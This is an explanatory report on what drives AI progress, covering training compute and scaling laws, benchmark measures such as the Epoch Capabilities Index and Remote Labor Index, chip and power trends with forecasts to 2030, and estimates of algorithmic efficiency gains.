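# What drives AI progress: algorithms, data, hardware, investment and policy

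## What AI progress means and what drives it

Artificial intelligence (AI) progresses when newer systems do things that older ones could not, or do the same things more reliably or at lower cost. This progress comes from training systems with more computing power, better algorithms and better data. Commercial investment and government policy largely determine how much of each a developer can obtain. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) attributes much of the recent improvement to building larger versions of existing kinds of system. For most of the field's history, many researchers had expected that capable systems would need a long run of scientific breakthroughs. Researchers still disagree about how much of the recent improvement came from size and how much from better methods, partly because they measure different things.

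### How developers train a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (three English words make about four tokens), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer's computers run text through the model, compare its predicted probabilities for the next token with the token that actually followed, and adjust each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. They repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

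A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions or finish a task. Developers teach it to do both in post-training, which now consists mostly of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training also produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

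Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. For pretraining, a simple approximation gives the total:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much compute, which adds another 4 FLOP per parameter.

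Google DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 6 gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A single high-end graphics card of the sort Our World in Data uses for comparison would need more than 500 years to do that much computation. The approximation covers only pretraining, so it understates the total for a model with a lot of post-training.

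### The scaling law

Pretraining has a natural metric, the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. Some developers report it as log-perplexity. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

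Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and proposed what has become the standard formula, or scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N and D are again parameters and tokens, and the remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many different words could begin the next sentence. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters to capture every pattern in language, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited sample of text.

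The constants in the original paper were inaccurate because the fitting program had stopped too early. They implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20 and the team's two other methods also gave roughly 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the runs and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. These values give a best ratio of about 20. With them, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the parameter term, and doubling the tokens removes about 22% of the data term. Each further doubling removes the same fraction of a smaller remainder, so returns diminish. The loss cannot fall below E plus the data term, however large the model grows.

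Chinchilla and an older DeepMind model, Gopher, illustrate the formula. DeepMind used roughly the same compute to train each but divided it differently between model size and training data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^a) | 0.050 | 0.082 |
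| Loss from limited data (B/D^b) | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. The gap between the two totals is small, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

The formula has two limitations for forecasting. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers often train a smaller model on far more text than that because it is cheaper to run once it has users. The formula also becomes less accurate when applied to larger training runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions grew worse as the gap in compute widened.

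### Measuring what models can do

Pretraining loss is a precise but incomplete measure. Its value depends on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so figures from different companies are not directly comparable. It also describes the model before post-training, so it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. There is also no obvious way to tell from a loss of 1.97 which tasks the model can do.

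Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score, measure ability more directly. But a benchmark is informative only while models get some of it right and some wrong, and that period is often short. In late 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) ranked FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, among the most difficult benchmarks it compared. About a year later, OpenAI's announcement of a new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 98%, which leaves the test hardly able to measure further progress in mathematics. Developers can also tune a model to the tests, which raises its scores more than its usefulness.

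Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gets around saturation by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues' method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve with the difference between the two. It is 50% when they are equal and close to 100% when the model's capability is far above the benchmark's difficulty. The method then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they haven't been tested on the same benchmarks, as long as enough other models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks to connect them.

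On this scale, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

A single number hides differences between kinds of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. The index also shares the limits of the benchmarks it combines, most of which consist of tidy problems with checkable answers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

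*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring paid work. It uses 240 projects, such as product animations, architectural drawings and data analyses, that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with software tools, receives the brief and the input files. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its result as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

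In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that this model, the second after Fable 5 in the same line, passed on 41.3%, about double the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

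Part of this rise comes from better testing. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the earliest runs limited agents to one hour and gave them little of the relevant software. By July 2026 the agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise drafts. The models matter too, since GPT-5.5 managed only 6.3% in the same round, although its budget was $50 per project against $150 for Fable 5. The index also covers a narrow range of work. Its projects lean towards visual and audio work and come with everything the worker needs, whereas most jobs involve asking questions, handling interruptions and knowing the business. Brand and Burnham expect progress on the index to track usefulness, but they would not take even a very high score as evidence that whole professions had been automated.

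### Software progress and effective compute

AI models can score higher because of larger training runs or better methods, and the scores alone do not show how much each contributed. To separate the two, researchers measure improvements in methods by how much compute they save. If a new algorithm or a cleaner data set lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the training compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. Software progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability. Many researchers call this "algorithmic progress", a name that Epoch AI considers misleading because much of the gain may come from better data.

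Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the software's compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 10^25 FLOP. This year it uses four times as much compute, and its software has become three times as efficient. Its effective compute is 4 × 3 = 12 times last year's, so the developer would have needed 12 × 10^25 FLOP to build this year's model with last year's software.

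The calculation assumes that an algorithmic improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, but some improvements save more at larger scales. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a very small training run and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. When a developer buys more compute in such cases, it also gets a larger benefit from the algorithm it already has, so the progress can't be cleanly divided between compute and algorithms.

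### Direct and indirect drivers

Compute, algorithms and data drive AI progress directly, because they are used to train a model and a change in any of them changes the result. Investment and policy drive it indirectly, by changing the supply of the other three. Investment pays for chips, researchers and data. Governments can subsidise data centres, fund public scientific databases or ban chip exports.

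Keeping the two groups apart prevents double counting. Suppose a government gives a company $1 billion, and the company spends it on chips and uses them to train a better model. An analyst can credit the improvement to the additional compute or to the subsidy that paid for it, but adding the two would count the same improvement twice. It may also be wrong to credit the subsidy with the whole effect of the chips, because the company might have bought some of them anyway.

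The direct drivers also overlap. Under C = 6ND, training a model of a given size on twice as many tokens takes twice the compute, so using more data and using more compute are often the same decision. Better data, by contrast, lowers the compute needed for a given capability, so researchers count it as software progress.

### Three meanings of "contributes most"

People who ask which driver contributes most may be asking about the past, about the next investment or about the bottleneck.

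A natural way to measure how much a driver contributed to past progress is its share of the total gain. Because gains in effective compute multiply, analysts use logarithms to calculate these shares. In the example above, the 4-fold rise in compute accounts for 56% of the 12-fold total and the 3-fold software gain for 44%. Estimates of the real shares differ widely.

Someone with a budget wants to know which input would help most if increased now, and that may not be the input that has contributed most so far. When Hoffmann and colleagues wrote in 2022, most of the advances in language modelling had come from larger models. Yet by the formula above, doubling Gopher's parameters would have lowered its loss by about 0.011, while doubling its training tokens would have lowered it by about 0.030 with the same amount of compute. Doubling one input may also cost far more than doubling another,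 so the input that helps more per doubling may help less per dollar.

The scarcest input is the one that a developer cannot readily get more of at any reasonable price. The developer of a model like Gopher might know that more text would help most but have no more good text to use. This problem is common in biology, where a single data point can require a laboratory measurement. Scarcity also changes over time. An input may account for most past progress because it was plentiful, then hold back the next advance once it runs short.

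## Chips, data centres and the growth of training compute

Training compute depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are, how much of that speed the training program achieves and how long the run lasts. Multiplying the four gives the total:

C = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × duration

If a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each averages 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, the training run uses about 3 × 10^26 FLOP (100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds). That is roughly 500 times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

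Most of these chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which began as chips for computer graphics and perform many multiplications at once. The peak speed in the example is close to that of Nvidia's H100. Analysts often express the capacity of other chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed.

No program reaches a chip's peak speed, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B reached about 40% of peak, based on figures in Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* Its 16,000 H100s could have performed about 10^26 FLOP at full speed over the 72 days of training, but the run used 4 × 10^25. Better software can raise the share. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally, reported that software alone had made the company's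 older A100 chips up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests.

### How fast each part has grown

From 1950 to 2010, the compute used to train AI systems doubled about every two years, according to Our World in Data. Since then it has doubled about every six months. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

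An earlier Epoch AI analysis covered models from 2018 onwards that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. It found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, and it split that growth into three component rates. The shares below are calculated from the logarithms of those rates.

| | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
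| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 33% |

The three rates multiply to only 3.6 because Epoch AI did not have all three figures for every model. The rate for chip speed depends on the starting year, rising to 1.6 times a year if the series begins in 2017. The share of peak speed that chips achieved may also have grown by about 1.1 times a year, but that estimate is based on 22 models, and Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown.

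Longer runs cannot keep contributing a third of the growth in training compute. GPT-4 reportedly trained for about 100 days, and if run length grew 1.53 times a year from there, it would reach about a year after three years. Developers have good reason to stop lengthening runs before then, since a model that takes more than a year to train misses the better methods and chips that appear in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in the computing power of the hardware behind frontier runs at about 2.4 times a year. Growth in training compute would slow to that rate once runs stopped getting longer, unless developers added chips faster.

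### Better hardware and higher spending

Faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth in the table. They also cost more, so chip speed alone overstates how much developers save, and performance per dollar is a more useful measure. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. For example, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its 2016 predecessor, the P100, and performs about 200 times as much computation, adjusted for the number of bits in each operation.

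Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures use peak speeds and purchase prices, so a developer that rents its chips may not benefit for a while. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because demand grew faster than supply.

Higher spending explains most of the growth in frontier training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and training cost by a factor of 3.5. The remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from cheaper computation. On a logarithmic scale, spending therefore accounts for about 78% of the growth and cheaper computation for 22%. Spending here includes both buying more chips and using chips for longer.

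Across the whole industry, spending and performance per dollar contribute more equally to the growth in computing power than they do at the frontier. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year, so spending must have risen about 1.7-fold a year, accounting for a little under 60% of the growth. Frontier developers have relied more heavily on spending because they took a growing share of the world's chips.

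Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, calculated the total computing power of the hardware in use in the United States over several decades. Over this longer period, by contrast, almost all the growth came from the falling price of computation, while investment rose much more slowly. They also found that Nvidia's revenue grew from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, a sign that money was moving quickly towards the kind of chips AI uses.

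### What makes a chip faster at AI

Smaller transistors allow more circuits on a chip and use less energy per operation. They are the traditional source of progress in computing, but they explain only a small part of the recent gains in AI. Dally compared Nvidia's chips from 2012 to 2023 on inference (running a trained model) and found that the peak speed of a single chip had risen about 1,000-fold.

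| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers with fewer bits | 16× | 40% |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5× | 37% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 10% |

Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but arithmetic on them needs smaller circuits and less energy. In Dally's figures, a 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a 32-bit one takes 3.7. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well. Developers once trained them with 32-bit numbers, then moved to 16 bits, and have begun to use 8.

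The second gain came from doing more arithmetic per instruction. A chip uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs, but only 1.5 to do a single 16-bit multiplication and addition, so almost all the energy goes on overhead. In 2017, Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in response to one instruction. A first-generation tensor core performed 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. Each tensor core instruction does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic for the same 30 picojoules of overhead.

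The split probably understates the contribution of smaller transistors, which also made room for the tensor cores. The 1,000-fold figure overstates progress in training, where developers usually need more bits than in inference. Its final factor of two applies only if half the numbers in a network are zeros in a set pattern. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, avoided mixing number formats and found that speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, or grew about 62% a year. Estimates of the growth rate that count each move to fewer bits as progress are nearly twice as high. Such moves must end soon, because the newest chips already support 4-bit numbers.

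Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Its capacity and its bandwidth, the rate at which data move between memory and the processor, doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At these rates, arithmetic speed increases about 130-fold over a decade, and bandwidth only 8-fold. The gap matters because reading one 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules of energy, over 170 times as much as multiplying it.

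Limited memory bandwidth doesn't slow training much, since the chip can read a parameter once and apply it to many tokens. A model writing an answer produces one token at a time and has to read its parameters again for each, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. Peak FLOP can therefore be a poor guide to how many users a company can serve. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while the computing power of its chips had grown 2.6-fold.

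Large models also need fast links between chips. Dally estimates that one copy of GPT-4's parameters fills the memory of 20 GPUs, which must exchange intermediate results at every step. Nvidia's fastest links could join up to 256 H100s, and slower network cables connected tens of thousands. Without these links, a developer could not use so many chips on one model, though the links do not raise the peak speed of any chip.

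### A forecast for 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep quadrupling every year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each physical limit would allow and concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible. It expected power to be the first obstacle and chip production the second.

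| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Communication delay | not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

### Packaging, memory and fabrication

An AI chip consists of one or more processors surrounded by stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Factories make the processors and the memory separately, then mount them side by side on a base with very fine wiring. This last step, called advanced packaging, needs specialised equipment and trained staff. In 2024, packaging and memory limited the supply of AI chips more than processor fabrication did. Epoch AI calculated that the 2 million Nvidia H100 chips expected that year would use only about 5% of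 the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors.

TSMC was then raising its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month to about 35,000 within a year, and planned to expand it by 60% a year through 2026. Makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold nearly all their output until 2026. Epoch AI therefore expected the number of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would require about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide if one developer could obtain a fifth of them.

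Chip production has kept pace so far. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the world's stock had tripled in a year. If it kept tripling every year, it would pass 100 million during 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in chips it builds with Google, roughly as many H100s as analysts had expected Nvidia to ship in all of 2024.

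### Electrical power

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of the servers, network and cooling, so the 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts. The run that Epoch AI projected for 2030 is 5,000 times larger but would need only about 200 times the power, or about 6 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long, which together cut the power requirement by a factor of 24. US power stations have a combined capacity of about 1,200 GW.

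Developers can afford the electricity this growth requires. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 power would cost about 40% as much as the chips it supplies, even if developers had to pay for new power stations. A gas or solar plant can be built in under two years, but new plants in the United States have recently waited about five years to join the grid, and a long transmission line takes about ten, partly because of permits and local opposition.

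Developers have responded by generating electricity on site. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that xAI, which makes the Grok models, used mobile generators at its Colossus data centre in Memphis because the local grid could not supply enough power. Amazon and Meta have been developing gas power plants beside their largest data centres, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*.

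A single campus reached the lower end of the forecast about four years early. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that in November 2026 Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, could supply 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware. Colossus 2, the successor to xAI's first Memphis site, had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had 824. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

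Known plans imply slower growth. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW in 2028, well short of 6 GW. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years, so they still have time to begin larger ones before 2030. They could also spread a training run over several sites.

### Communication delay

During training, the chips process a batch of text, combine their corrections to the parameters and only then start on the next batch. Extra chips let a developer process larger batches, but beyond a certain size, enlarging the batch adds little to what the model learns. Further training then requires more batches, and each takes a minimum time because data must pass through the model's layers in order.

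Epoch AI considered a training run using data centres spread across the United States on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each model update needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run therefore has time for about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model could train on about 10^16 tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP, or 300 times the compute of the run projected for 2030.

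Inside a data centre, the delays are much shorter but occur at every layer. Each layer requires four matrix multiplications in sequence to make the prediction and four more to compute the corrections. Each multiplication, including the exchange of results between chips, takes about 14 microseconds, so a layer takes at least 110 microseconds per batch. Larger clusters add further delay. Taking this into account, Epoch AI estimated a ceiling of between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. The batch size behind these figures is a guess based on rumours about GPT-4, but delay would matter before 2030 only if that guess were far too high.

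### Progress towards the forecast by late 2026

Colossus 2 was the largest known data centre by computing power in November 2026, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Using all of it for 90 days at 40% of peak would give about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The projected training run for 2030 is about 40 times larger. Training for three times as long would cover part of that increase, and 8-bit arithmetic could double the computing power of the same hardware. The hardware would then have to grow about sevenfold in four years, much more slowly than it has been growing.

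Training runs are harder to check because companies have disclosed little about them since early 2025. As of July 2026, the largest run in Epoch AI's public records was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of what Colossus 2 could do in 90 days. Larger runs may have gone unrecorded, and companies rarely devote a whole site to one model. The evidence supports Epoch AI's claim that the run will be physically possible, but it does not show that anyone will carry it out.

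Developers' share of the world's chips may limit their growth sooner than any physical limit does. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing by about 4 times a year and the world's by about 3 times. Epoch AI calculates that if both companies kept outgrowing the world total at that pace, they would use about 80% of it within five years. They could then grow only as fast as total production, unless the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year from a level already close to $1 trillion. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

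### How developers divide their compute

Developers use their chips to train models, to run experiments that test new ideas, and to answer users. Epoch AI has estimated that each use accounts for roughly a third of AI's power demand. In its 2024 study, it had expected training to take a much larger share, because it assumed that a developer would use about as much compute to serve a model as to train it. If training compute quadruples every year, serving last year's model takes a quarter as much compute as training the next one, so training takes 80% of the combined total. Heavy use of AI agents has since raised the demand for answers, and chips that are busy producing answers can't be used for training.

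Training compute is divided mainly between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When reasoning models appeared in 2024, reinforcement learning used only a small fraction of the compute that pretraining did, so developers could increase it quickly at little extra cost. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold three times while pretraining stayed the same, it would reach ten times pretraining compute.

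| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute and pretraining stays fixed, the first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 9% to the total. The second nearly doubles the total, which is still less than a normal year's growth at the frontier. The third would need 5.5 times as many chips or a much longer run. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, it can't grow much faster than the total, so the rapid increase can happen only once. The two were probably already close to equal for Grok 4, released in July 2025.

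This could mean that part of the recent acceleration in AI was temporary. If easy growth in reinforcement learning caused the faster rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index since the first reasoning models, the pace should have fallen once that growth ran out. By November 2026, more than two years after those first models, Epoch AI still described the rise as linear. Either most developers had more room than xAI to scale up reinforcement learning, or other improvements had kept up the pace.

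## How better algorithms reduce the computing power needed

Researchers have usually assumed that a better algorithm cuts training compute by the same factor at any scale. This factor is called the algorithm's compute-equivalent gain. Experiments since 2025 suggest that the most important improvements cut compute by a much larger factor in large training runs than in small ones. If so, part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from training larger models.

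### Constant gains and growing gains

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the gain from a better algorithm as a function of compute, f(C). If the old algorithm reaches a certain loss with compute C, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). For example, if f(10^20) = 5, the new algorithm needs only 2 × 10^19 FLOP to reach the same loss as the old one does with 10^20 FLOP.

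On a chart with logarithmic scales, each algorithm's loss, minus the irreducible loss, falls along a roughly straight line as compute grows. The gain is the horizontal distance between the old line and the new one. Some improvements shift the line sideways without changing its slope, so the gain is the same at every scale. Others make the line steeper, so the gain grows with compute. The table compares two hypothetical improvements, one of each kind, that both have a gain of 3 at 10^18 FLOP.

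| Compute with the old algorithm (FLOP) | Compute needed after a parallel shift | Compute needed after a change of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^17 (gain 3×) | 3.3 × 10^17 (gain 3×) |
| 10^20 | 3.3 × 10^19 (gain 3×) | 8.3 × 10^18 (gain 12×) |
| 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^21 (gain 3×) | 2.1 × 10^20 (gain 48×) |

A researcher who tested both at 10^18 FLOP would see no difference between them.

A straight line on this chart has the formula L − E = K/C^s, where s is its slope and K sets its height. Setting the old and new losses equal gives

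f(C) = constant × C^(1 − s_old/s_new)

If the two lines have the same slope, the exponent is zero and the gain is constant, but if the new line is steeper, the exponent is positive and the gain rises with compute.

### What changed in language models after 2012

Before the Transformer, many leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each one, so a chip cannot process a token until it has finished the one before. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, uses attention instead. For each token, the model calculates how relevant every earlier token is and draws information directly from the relevant ones. This lets chips process all the tokens of a training text at once, although the work of comparing tokens grows with the square of the text's length.

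Researchers also improved the parts around this core, including the optimiser, the rule that turns each error into an adjustment of the parameters. The older method, stochastic gradient descent, applies one step size to all parameters, while Adam and its variant AdamW adapt the step for each. Normalisation rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a workable range. Moving it from after each layer to before it made training more stable.

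A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of a layer with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore hold many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. It still has to store all its experts and move tokens between chips, which makes the design most attractive for large systems.

Developers also changed how they divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as only C^0.27, where C is compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. According to later research cited by Gundlach and colleagues, the earlier advice was wrong because its experiments used small models, left some parameters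 out of the count and kept the warm-up phase of training at a fixed length.

Under Kaplan's rule, a model trained with Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP would have about 810 billion parameters and train on about 120 billion tokens. That is more than ten times Chinchilla's parameters and less than a tenth of its tokens. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's. It gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, where the rules nearly agree, a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and a gain of about 14-fold at Chinchilla's budget.

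The formula probably overstates what developers gained in practice. It assumes they had followed Kaplan's rule, but DeepMind gave Gopher less than half the parameters that the rule gives for its training compute. The formula also uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues reduce the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP from 3.7 to a little over 2.

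### Small gains in small experiments

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 published evaluations. Their results imply that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced this gain.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Starting from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time, usually with an older one, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

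| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer non-linear function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the step size during training | under 1.05× |

Multiplying all the individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but a direct comparison of the modern Transformer with an LSTM found only a 7.9-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern model suit one another, so swapping in one old part does more harm than that part did in the older model. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car.

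The size of the shortfall depends on the measurement method. For four changes made since the first Transformer, the gains from each change taken separately predict a combined gain of 3.55. The lines fitted across model sizes give 1.33, but individual training runs give 2.7. For the full step from LSTM to modern Transformer, individual runs give 5.9, which is further below the prediction than 7.9.

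The researchers then included estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, about 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. That brought the combined gain to a factor of about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### A gap that widens with compute

To look for changes in slope, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. To reach a lower loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted slopes were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. By the formula above, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM by about 1.9.

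The slope for a "retro" Transformer, with four components returned to older forms, was 0.089, close to that of the modern version, so the smaller inventions mostly shifted the line without changing its slope. Changing the optimiser made little difference to the slope either.

Finally, they extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they used to represent notable models in 2023. At that scale, the gains from the improvements they studied multiply to 3,360. Each improvement's share of the total is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of 3,360.

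| Change | Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and smaller changes | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

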